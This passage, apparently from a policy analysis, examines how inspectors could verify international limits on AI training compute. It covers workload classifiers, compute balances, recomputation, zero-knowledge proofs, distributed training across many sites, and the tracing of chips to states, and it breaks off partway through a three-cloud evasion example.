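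Even if no one disguised their training runs, false alarms would be a problem at a large site. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.9% of training but also flagged about 3% of other work. If 290 of a site's 10,000 chips were secretly being used for training, the classifier would flag about 287 of them along with 297 chips doing other work, so about half the alarms would be false. Repeated readings would eliminate some false alarms, but not those that a particular kind of permitted work triggers every time.

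The counters are useful only if nobody can forge their readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume that nobody can, but present chips don't guarantee it. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the readings. They propose that an inspector send the chip a puzzle and time the answer, since a chip doing other work will respond late. The delay can show that a chip is busy but not what it is working on.

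The runs measured in these studies used at most eight chips, all made by Nvidia. An agreement with China would also need tests on Huawei chips.

### Comparing a chip with its own record

Scher and Thiergart expected classifiers of this kind to be easy to fool, for example by a state that makes its training 20% slower so that it looks like inference. Most of the disguises in the 2026 experiments slowed training by more than that, but a state could still accept the slowdown.

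They were more hopeful about what Kimpson calls a signature check. Inspectors get temporary access to the code, confirm that the chips are doing permitted work and record the signals. After that, they monitor only the signals and check for differences from the recording. A violator would then have to imitate one particular job rather than inference in general.

Kimpson tested the idea on 23.4 hours of electrical current recordings from an H200. The detector learned only from permitted work, but it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training. In a separate day of recordings, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

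These are the best results of any of the experiments, but the test was easy in some respects. The chip was idle for most of the 8.8 hours and spent less than half an hour on inference, which is too little to rule out a rate of six false alarms an hour. The model had 168 million weights, about a four-hundredth of the 70 billion in the earlier example, and Kimpson did not adapt the disguises to the detector.

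The detector's accuracy also depends on the original recording. If the recording leaves out some kind of permitted work, the detector will usually raise a false alarm whenever that work runs, and the inspectors will notice the mistake. A recording that contains training is worse, because the detector may then accept training as normal and raise no alarm. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recording, spread it over several days and test the detector with training they have arranged themselves. A recording from a single session led to false alarms on 29% of ordinary text generation on other days.

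An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. An undeclared physics simulation would also set it off, so Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation. This approach may suit a site that runs a few models for months. A commercial cloud whose customers run new programs every day would have to declare and record all of them, and Kimpson did not test how the burden grows with the number of programs.

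### Limits on communication

Inspectors could also make a large training run impractical instead of trying to recognise one. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and a very slow connection to everything else. This can work because text takes up so little space. Suppose a pod runs a model with 70 billion weights and generates 100,000 pieces of text a second, at two bytes each. It needs 1.6 megabits per second, so a cap of 10 megabits would not get in its way. To train one model together, the pods would have to exchange 140 GB of corrections at every step:

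140 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 ÷ 10⁷ bits per second = 112,000 seconds ≈ 31 hours.

Without the cap, a whole step takes about a second.

Inspectors could check such a limit by examining the network equipment and installing cameras, without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart consider it one of the most effective options if states need an agreement soon. But it would hamper services that handle images or video, and training methods that need less communication would weaken it. A pod can also train by itself. On the assumptions used earlier, 128 H100s would need about 22 years for a run of 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but only seven and a half months to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Pods therefore work well only for enforcing high limits on training compute.

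Limiting monitoring equipment to a slow connection can also reassure the inspected state that the equipment will not be used to steal its models. At one byte per weight, a model with 70 billion weights is 560 billion bits long. A device limited to 5 kilobits per second would need 112 million seconds, or more than three years, to send it. But the same device could send 54 megabytes in a day, which is plenty for the source code of a new training method, so the limit protects weights much better than ideas.

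Inspectors might classify workloads by their network traffic. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests taking measurements from network switches as well as chips. The 2026 experiments did not test this at the scale of a data centre. Rahman and Tajdari think training on many chips is harder to hide than training on one, partly because of the traffic between the chips.

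Pods would require only minor changes to existing equipment, whereas most of the other technical measures that Scher and Thiergart reviewed in 2024 needed years of research. They thought engineers could design and test a secure processor in less than two years. The processor, sealed in a tamper-proof box with an existing chip, would check or restrict that chip's work. Building the same protection into the chips themselves might take three to five years.

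### When training is mostly inference

Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and inference less useful, because the model learns from its own attempts at a problem. Generating these attempts is ordinary inference, and it can run on different chips from those that update the model.

How much of the work is inference depends on how many attempts the developer discards. If generating a word takes one unit of computing, training on it takes about three. A developer who generates *n* words for each word used in training therefore has

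inference share = n ÷ (n + 3).

Generating attempts takes 25% of the run's FLOP if the developer trains on every attempt, and 77% if only one in ten is worth training on. Its share of chip time is probably higher, since chips generate text less efficiently than they train on it. At 77%, an inspector who classified every chip correctly would still record most of the run as inference. A run of 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would look like a training run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP next to a busy inference service.

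We can learn little about this problem from the accuracy figures, because neither Kimpson nor Gargiulo and Kulp tested reinforcement learning. It also isn't among the kinds of training that Rahman and Tajdari list. Network traffic may be a better clue than power, because the chips that write the attempts need regular copies of the updated weights. With a cap of 10 megabits per second, each copy of a 70-billion-weight model would take almost 16 hours to arrive, even at one byte per weight. Communication limits might therefore slow reinforcement learning that a classifier would miss, although researchers still have to test this.

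*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules. One reason is that developers can increasingly improve a finished model's results by letting it compute for longer on each problem, which a limit on training compute does not restrict. Negotiators could count the outputs a model generates during reinforcement learning towards the size of a training run, but inspectors would then have to find out whether a given output went to a customer or back into training. A power meter can't show this, so they would need records, copies of network traffic or people willing to talk.

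### Six layers of checking

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose combining several kinds of evidence. Their working paper for RAND, a US research organisation, draws on published work and 18 expert interviews. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared work matches the operator's description, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues describe six layers, and think each, if fully implemented, could in principle verify compliance on its own.

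| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep protected logs of their work | Existing chips may be insecure, and the other side may not trust the supplier |
| Network taps | Devices intercept the data that chips exchange and check it against the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and other sensors indicate how much computing took place, and trusted machines check the declared work | Inspectors need separate trusted machines, and technical problems remain |
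| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for contradictions in what staff tell them | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

If each of the six layers misses half of all violations and the misses are independent, all six will miss the same violation only once in 64 cases (1.6%). But false alarms accumulate. If each layer has a 5% chance of raising one, the chance that at least one layer does so is 26%. The parties could agree to act only when at least two layers point to a violation, which would cut false alarms to about 3% but raise the share of missed violations to 11%.

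The layers would not be fully independent. A government that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. Network taps and physical sensors would both depend on trusted computers to analyse the data, so an attacker who compromised those computers could defeat both. If each of these pairs always failed together, the six layers would protect only as well as four independent ones, and together they would miss one violation in 16.

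Baker and colleagues designed the system for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so even a complete version might not detect a run on 290 chips. They expect that states could get around the three technical layers until engineers solve many problems, including how to build trusted computers and tamper-proof enclosures. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, so an agreement that had to start soon would rely heavily on what staff were willing to tell inspectors.

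## Checking how much computing a declared run used

A classifier can tell an inspector that a chip is training, but a cap on training compute also requires a total. Compute accounting gets at the total by drawing up a balance. The inspector works out how much computing the declared chips could have done in a period, then subtracts idle time and the work that the operator has declared:

unexplained work = capacity of the chips − idle time − declared work

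Inspectors can compare the FLOP used by declared work with the chips' total capacity, much as nuclear inspectors do a material balance for plutonium. Baker and colleagues reason that if declared work accounts for nearly all the capacity, the operator can't have carried out a large undeclared run on those chips. The number of chips used to calculate capacity has to come from the inventory.

### A balance for one quarter

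Take a site that can perform 10²⁷ FLOP in a quarter, which on the earlier assumptions means about 317,000 H100s. Suppose the operator submits these accounts:

| Entry | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Capacity | 10 × 10²⁶ |
| Idle or under repair | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Serving customers | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| Training and experiments | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Unexplained | 0 |

The accounts balance exactly, but if inspectors can measure the capacity only to within 5%, another 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP could have gone unnoticed. That is 50 times the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in the MIRI draft treaty and half of a higher limit of 10²⁶. To detect a run of 10²⁴ FLOP at this site, inspectors would need to measure the capacity with an error below 0.1%.

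Even with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, which is twice the error, inspectors would catch a run of that size only about 64% of the time if the 5% is a standard deviation and they accept a 5% false-alarm rate. A run would have to reach about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for them to have a 90% chance of catching it. A violator could also spread a run of 10²⁶ FLOP over four quarters, taking 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP from each. Adding up the four balances wouldn't help, because the error for the year would be at least 10²⁶ FLOP, as large as the run.

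The error, measured in FLOP, is smaller at smaller sites. A 5% error amounts to 10²⁴ FLOP a quarter at a site with about 6,300 H100s. But a large country has many such sites and could divide a violation among them.

### Why the error is hard to reduce

The share of peak speed that chips achieve is especially hard to estimate. According to Baker and colleagues, it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Suppose a developer declares a run of 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 H100s over 100 days, at 40% of peak. If the chips actually reached 50%, the run took only 80 days, leaving 20 days in which they could perform another 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

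Inspectors could guard against this by assuming that every operator runs at the highest known efficiency. But an honest operator that reaches 40% efficiency when 50% is possible could then account for only 80% of its chip time. Baker and colleagues also suggest estimating the operations from power measurements, or matching each chip's physical signals to a declared job, but these methods have the weaknesses described in the previous section.

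Chips also repeat work for legitimate reasons. To save memory, they often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. If they repeat the whole forward pass, they perform four operations for every three that training needs. An operator who claims to do this but stores the results instead can use a quarter of the claimed operations for something else. Crashes also force chips to repeat work, because the developer has to go back to the last saved copy of the weights. A run that crashes four times a day and loses half an hour of work each time repeats about 8% of its work.

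An operator could also declare 16-bit work but do it in the faster 8-bit format, finishing in about half the time. An agreement would therefore have to specify how much an operation in each format counts.

A dishonest operator can also pad the accounts. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do it:

- The operator claims to have run the same job more often than it did. Inspectors can look for duplicates.
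- The operator submits code containing pointless calculations, which it never performs. Automated code checks may find these, but Baker and colleagues consider this trick the hardest to counter.
- The operator declares inference whose answers it can predict cheaply without running the model. Inspectors can ask for the model's intermediate results as well as its answers.

Even with perfect measurements, the parties could disagree about which computing counts as part of a run. Suppose a model with 100 billion weights writes 5 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of synthetic training data. At about two operations per weight for each token, this takes 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer then trains a model with 10 billion weights on the text, a practice called distillation. At six operations per weight for each token, this takes 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The new model's own training is well below the draft treaty's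 limit, but adding the computing used to generate the data brings the total above it. If the larger model's original training also counts, the total could be many times the limit.

Scher and Thiergart confine their analysis to pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, but expect that agreements may later have to cover other stages. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) lists as unsolved the related problem of how to stop developers from disguising extra computing as training data. Negotiators could define which computing counts towards a run, but inspectors would then have to trace where the data came from.

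### Repeating a sample of the work

The balance relies on the operator's description of the declared work. Inspectors can test that description by repeating a small part of the work on trusted machines (recomputation). For a training run, this takes five steps.

1. Before the run, the developer computes a cryptographic hash of the code, the starting weights and the data, and gives it to the inspector. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. It doesn't disclose the contents, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.
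2. During the run, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and hands over a hash of each saved copy.
3. The inspector picks pairs of neighbouring copies at random. The developer can no longer alter the records to suit the choice, because the inspector already has the hashes.
4. The developer loads the chosen copies, with the code and data for the stretch between them, onto machines that both sides trust and that have no outside connection. These machines check the files against the hashes, repeat the training from the earlier copy and compare the result with the later one.
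5. The inspector receives only the verdict.

If a fraction *f* of the declared work is false and the inspector checks *n* random samples, the chance of catching at least one false sample is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of the work is false, checking 300 samples gives inspectors a 95% chance of finding a false one. The number of samples doesn't depend on the size of the run, so checking can take little computing. At the site with a capacity of 10²⁷ FLOP, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP disguised as customer service would be about 0.1% of the work, and inspectors would need about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of finding it. If each sample were a millionth of the site's quarterly capacity, repeating them all would take about 950 H100s for a quarter. Sampling can therefore find a violation far too small to disturb the balance, but only if the operator included it in the declared work under a false description.

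The formula assumes that every false sample fails the test. A developer might join parts of two runs and present them as one. If the record has 10,000 stretches and only the join is false, 300 samples have a 3% chance of including it. Inspectors would therefore check every stretch with a test that takes little computing, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. A developer could also write "training" code that copies finished weights from the data file instead of calculating them.

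Baker and colleagues list further defences. The inspector can insist on random starting weights and a random order for the data, and can check that each saved model has memorised the data it was just trained on. Limited experiments support some of these defences, but nobody has proved that the defences rule out all forgeries. A random order can't be fixed in advance for reinforcement learning, because the model generates its training data during training.

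### Shavit's scheme

These proposals draw heavily on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). The paper takes proof of learning, a technique invented to help developers prove that they had trained a particular model, and adapts it to check developers who might be hiding a run.

In Shavit's scheme, firmware (built-in software) on every monitored chip would pause the chip at random moments and hash the weights in its memory. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, read the hashes and ask the developer for the record of the run behind each one. A developer that left a forbidden run out of its declarations would risk being caught, because any chip used in that run might hold a hash that could not be traced to a declared run.

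The table gives Shavit's estimates of how many chips inspectors must check each year to have a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. Each chip logs its weights once every ten days on average.

| Training limit | Owner with 100,000 H100s | Owner with 10 million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

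The 90% figure applies only to runs at least twice as large as the limit, since a hash from the permitted part of a run is not evidence of a violation. Shavit assumed that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year and concluded that a body about the size of the IAEA's inspectorate could monitor runs of 10²⁵ FLOP worldwide. The draft treaty's limit is one-tenth of that, and the stock of chips has grown. By the same method, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would require about 1.5 million checks a year and up to 1,500 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

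Many chips already sold lack the security features the scheme needs. AI chips also run climate models and other programs, and Shavit found no straightforward way for the firmware to recognise which jobs are neural-network training. The scheme would therefore have to exempt some chips, and its guarantee would cover only the rest.

### When an honest repetition does not match

Recomputation is difficult because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the sum to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. An AI chip adds huge quantities of numbers in an order that can vary between runs, and the small differences grow as training continues.

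Badash, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, point out that the same model with the same input and random seed can give different results on different chips. An inspector who demanded an exact match would therefore accuse honest developers. Allowing a tolerance avoids this, but lets a forger alter results within that tolerance.

Researchers have largely solved the problem of reproducing outputs exactly for inference on Nvidia chips. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that outputs can match to the last bit, without slowing the service, if the operator records details such as the type of chip and the number of requests processed together, and the software avoids operations in which the order of additions varies. If inspectors check few enough samples, they can use software that imitates the chip. This would be useful between rivals,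 because the inspector would not need to trust an AI chip that the other side might have tampered with. *EigenAI* (2026) controls the conditions more tightly by requiring exact software versions, so that an answer can be checked by comparing two strings of bytes.

Developers can make training exactly repeatable too, but this slows the run. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) puts the slowdown at 1.6–8.2% for a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s. If chips divide the calculations within each layer of the model, as large runs often require, present settings for repeatable results reduce the bandwidth between the chips by 64–89%. The paper proposes special software to avoid this loss.

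### Proof without handing over the files

Recomputation requires the developer to load its code and weights onto a machine that the other side also trusts. Scher and Thiergart warn that by the time states need such an agreement, the code and weights could be among their most closely guarded secrets. A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer keep these files on its own machines and still show the inspector mathematically that the calculation was correct.

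Proving a training run has been prohibitively expensive. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that the proof takes about 500,000 times as much computing as the run itself, which would come to $50 trillion for a run that cost $100 million. Earlier methods also convert the model to simplified arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed.

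The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues combines proofs with sampling. The developer commits to its intermediate results during the run, and devices on the network record what the servers send one another. Later, an inspector picks individual numbers from a training step, and the developer proves that each is correct. With 4,605 samples, the chance of missing an error that affects 1% of the numbers is about 10⁻²⁰. Each proof also updates a running total of FLOP, and the developer can't produce a valid proof once the total passes the agreed limit. The estimated overhead for training is 2–10%, mostly from making results repeatable, with the rest mainly from computing hashes.

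This is still a plan, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a usable prototype to take about three years. They list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, which nobody has demonstrated for a model with even a million weights. The paper also describes a system that proved one fine-tuning step on a model with 13 billion weights, so the claim presumably refers to proofs in the chips' own arithmetic. The design covers only pre-training of models that use all their weights for every token, which excludes reinforcement learning and sparse models such as DeepSeek-V3.

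Proofs of inference are much further along. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for previous methods, though it relies on statistical differences between models. Such a method could help during a pause, when operators have to show that their chips are running existing models.

### Showing that the work comes in small pieces

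*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a way to rule out frontier training without classifying the code. An inference service handles many jobs that don't depend on each other's results. Each job needs the fixed model, some text and a limited amount of computing. In training, however, every step depends on the weights that the previous steps produced.

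A text of a million tokens takes up about 2 MB, while training a model with 70 billion weights needs 1.1 TB of memory, over 500,000 times as much. If an operator can show that it could reproduce each output from the fixed model and a small input, there is little room for one job to pass an unfinished model to the next. The paper argues that a data centre could not pass this check while carrying out a frontier training run, even with an algorithm designed to evade the check. The operator would not have to reveal confidential information.

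This is attractive for a pause on frontier training but less clearly suited to a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, because the argument depends on the large gap between frontier training and a single inference job. Small models, or methods that change only a few of the weights, would narrow that gap.

### What has been built

| Part of the system | Stage reached |
|---|---|
| Exact repetition of inference | Demonstrated on Nvidia chips |
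| Exact repetition of training | Possible now, but slower; some large runs need new software to keep the cost down |
| Tests for forged training records | Limited experiments |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | Demonstrated on models with up to 13 billion weights |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of a frontier training run | Design only |
| Firmware that logs weights, as Shavit proposed | Design only |
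| Proofs of compartmentalisation | Protocols and theoretical arguments |
| A compute balance for a whole data centre | Methods outlined; achievable error unknown |

The equipment for collecting evidence is also immature. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose devices that hash everything entering or leaving a data centre, so that an auditor can later demand the original data and check it. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a similar design, the Glass Perimeter, as in early development, with mostly engineering work left to do. MIRI's design for a complete system relies on such devices and is still a working draft. Baker and colleagues write that engineers have yet to build the trusted machines for recomputation.

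### What a match proves

If the repeated samples match, the inspector has strong evidence that the declared work leads to the declared result, but the match doesn't show which chips did the work. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for proving inference, reports the same limit, since its proofs establish only that the provider possesses a valid record of the calculation. A state with hidden chips could do its declared work on them and use the better-connected declared site for a forbidden run. A developer could also present old work as new. Baker and colleagues suggest having the inspector supply a random number that must enter the calculation, which would show that the work took place after the inspector supplied the number.

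Matching samples also do not show that the operator declared everything. To show that, the verified work has to add up to the site's full capacity, and the error in the balance matters again. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests requiring proof that accounts for more than 95% of a site's computing, so that developers could secretly use no more than 5% to generate attempts for reinforcement learning. At the example site, 5% is the work of about 16,000 H100s. Hashing the traffic would make it harder to get the results of hidden work out of the building, but Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly prevent that work.

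All these checks cover only the chips that inspectors know about. A developer can provide a flawless record of a declared run while a second run takes place at an undeclared site.

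## Training spread over many sites, and who is responsible for it

A developer can divide an undeclared training run among several data centres, or among rooms too small for anyone to register, and have them exchange results over the internet. In War on the Rocks, Daley distinguishes this from the problem of a hidden cluster. Verifiers may already know about every site involved, but they still have to work out that the sites are training one model, and whose model it is.

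### How distant sites train one model

An internet connection is far too slow for chips to combine their corrections after every step, as they do in an ordinary run. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take 5,000 years to train, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, avoids most of this traffic.

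1. Each site gets a full copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. It trains its copy alone for dozens or hundreds of steps.
3. It calculates how much each weight has changed since the last exchange and sends only the changes.
4. A coordinator averages the changes from all the sites and uses the result to update the shared model. Every site then continues from the new version.

Exchanging updates every 100 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic 100-fold. Developers can cut it further by sending only the largest changes, at low precision, and holding back the rest for a later round.

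With this method, each site needs enough memory for the whole model. The copies also drift apart between exchanges, so averaging them wastes some of the work. Epoch AI estimates from published experiments that training on eight sites instead of one has the same effect as dividing the compute by 1.5. A simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single site to get the same result.

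*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls a training run spread over many sites "distributed" if one organisation coordinates it, and "decentralised" if many people contribute chips without a central coordinator. A covert state programme would almost certainly be distributed. Most public experiments with training over the internet come from start-ups that hope to decentralise it.

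### What the experiments have achieved

In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 112 H100s at 14 sites. The chips spent about 82% of their time computing and most of the rest waiting for updates. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger run, on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. Up to 20 participants at a time contributed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips each. They exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed each update 146-fold, so a participant sent about 4,400 times less data than if it had sent the correction from every step in full. The chips were busy 94.5% of the time.

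The published connection speeds are hard to reconcile with that figure. Each compressed update is about 2 GB, and every participant has to download the updates from the other 19. At the stated limit of 500 megabits per second, this would take about ten minutes, but Lidin and colleagues report an average of 70 seconds. The limit may have applied to each chip rather than each participant. In that case, the run needed connections of several gigabits per second, which few homes or small offices have.

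Covenant-72B scores about as well on standard tests as Llama-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre and released in 2023. The comparison is rough because the two models learned from different data. At six operations per weight for each token, the run's size was

6 × 72 × 10⁹ × 1.1 × 10¹² ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP,

or about a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4 and just under half the limit in the MIRI draft treaty. Lidin and colleagues call it the largest collaborative run of its kind. *DiLoCoX* (2025) reports pre-training a model with 107 billion weights over a one-gigabit network, so the claim doesn't extend to every test of low-communication training.

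Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will this decade, mainly because volunteers and small companies can't gather enough chips. A state would have less trouble gathering them. At 20-fold a year, the largest internet runs double in size in less than three months, and a run twice the size of Covenant-72B would almost reach the draft treaty's limit.

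Large companies have other reasons to spread out their training. According to Kryś and colleagues, OpenAI and Google trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 across several data centres, partly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, over links of 2–5 gigabits per second. In a simulation with eight data centres, the paper's method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training.

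*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of DiLoCo that no longer waits for slow or broken sites. Eight groups of chips produced models with up to 9 billion weights that matched conventionally trained ones, and the method also worked with two generations of chips in one run. The tests with more than a million chips were simulations. The tolerance for missing sites is the most worrying feature for a verifier, because a violator could switch off one site before inspectors arrived and continue training at the others.

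### Finding a run made of small parts

The MIRI draft treaty requires owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated a developer that stays within this limit at every site, connects the sites at 100 megabits per second and has two years to finish. The table gives the cheapest configurations. The last two columns add the chance that someone exposes at least one site, assuming each site has an independent 1% or 0.1% chance of exposure during the run.

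| Total to reach | Sites | Hardware cost | Single-site run of equal quality | Exposure at 1% per site | Exposure at 0.1% per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 29% | 3% |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 99.8% | 46% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | over 99.9% | 99% |

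The large runs produce much weaker models than you would expect from their totals. Small sites can't hold a large model in memory, so the developer has to train a smaller one on far more text than is efficient. The estimates in the bottom rows are also the least certain, because they extrapolate from experiments with around 20 participants to hundreds or thousands. The run in the top row needs only two sites, and Google found almost no loss of quality with eight, though it tested smaller models.

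MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes that owners also register any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI expects this to nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and to require five times as many sites. But Rahman's two-site run uses exactly 16 H100s at each site, so it would fall just within the new limit. Linking the two sites for one job would violate the draft anyway, as MIRI points out, but the ban doesn't help inspectors find them.

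MIRI relies on three other ways to catch such a network. The first is the initial inventory, in which it expects states to leave few chips unaccounted for. The smuggling cases give little reason to expect such a complete count. Even a small gap could be enough, because Rahman's largest run needs about 75,000 H100s, or 0.14% of the stock extrapolated for the end of 2026, and the smallest needs 32.

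MIRI also expects whistleblowers to come forward, because technicians would have to set up and maintain tens of thousands of sites. In Rahman's simulation, even a 10²⁶ FLOP run needs fewer than 5,000 sites. Nobody has measured how likely a site is to be exposed, but the table shows that the whistleblower argument is convincing for thousands of sites at either rate and weak for two sites.

Under the third proposal, the United States and China could demand inspections at random or where they suspected a violation. MIRI thinks inspectors who find one site may find evidence there of the others, although the operator could disguise its network traffic. No one has tested this. All the sites have the same weights after an exchange, so finding two copies of one unfinished model in different buildings would be strong evidence that both were part of the same training run. Inspectors might not find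 this evidence if the operator had encrypted or deleted the copies. Traffic patterns may help less, because sites can exchange updates infrequently. INTELLECT-1's sites did so only once every 38 minutes, and Kryś and colleagues note that a developer could delay exchanges further to hide the pattern.

MIRI concludes that an evader is highly unlikely to keep such an operation secret. This is plausible for runs that need hundreds of sites, though the evidence is thin. It doesn't follow for a run that only slightly exceeds MIRI's limit.

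### From the chip to the state

After finding some of the chips, investigators still have to establish who was behind the run. The evidence links the hardware to a government step by step.

| Link | Record or test | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Chip to owner | Serial number, sales records, chip registry | Someone resells the chip or buys it through a shell company |
| Owner to cloud provider | Leases, maintenance records, a site visit | Owner, operator and landlord are different companies |
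| Provider to paying customer | Account records, identity checks, bank transfers | An intermediary rents the chips for someone else |
| Customer to developer | Login records, code, saved weights, interviews with staff | A contractor trains the model for the developer |
| Developer to state | Ownership, funding, licences, intercepted orders | Officials leave no written instructions |

Inspectors can check the first two links against physical objects and ordinary business records. The last may depend on intelligence that governments don't want to reveal. If investigators are 90% sure of each of the five links and the doubts are independent, they can be only 59% sure of the whole chain.

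In ordinary business, one company can already own the chips that another uses. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle and Google. Investigators who traced the ownership of those chips would have identified an American company rather than ByteDance.

### The US rule on rented chips

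The United States now requires some suppliers to follow this chain as far as the customer's parent company. Previously, Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced chips could apparently rent them abroad. An October 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China but did not expressly cover rental, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. The Commerce Department's export-control agency, BIS, now maintains that the rule covered rental all along.

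BIS released the new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Suppliers need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China or another restricted country. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 has 15,840 units, so the threshold is about 758 H100s.

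According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold can apply to a single data centre or to several that share work as a unified whole. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after receiving the chips. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers intermediaries that train models for companies in restricted countries. Suppliers must obtain information about a data centre's customers and their owners. If the data centre refuses to provide it, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use.

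Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, so Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was premature in saying on 20 November that remote access "has been curtailed", as The Straits Times reported. The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access.

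Using the parent company's headquarters as the test makes the rule easier to apply, because nobody has to prove who ordered a particular run, but it also makes the result depend on corporate structure. A start-up that moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore might fall outside the rule even if its engineers and investors stayed the same. Ownership tests have similar gaps. In September 2025 BIS extended its blacklists to companies at least half-owned by listed ones, which left out a company with a 49% listed owner. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) reports that the agency suspended this rule two months later, after trade negotiations with China.

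### A run divided among three clouds

Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP and a Chinese developer wants to exceed the limit. It uses clouds A and B in Malaysia and cloud C in Brazil. Three small companies each rent 250 H100s for 100 days and give the developer access. A holding company in another country pays all three.

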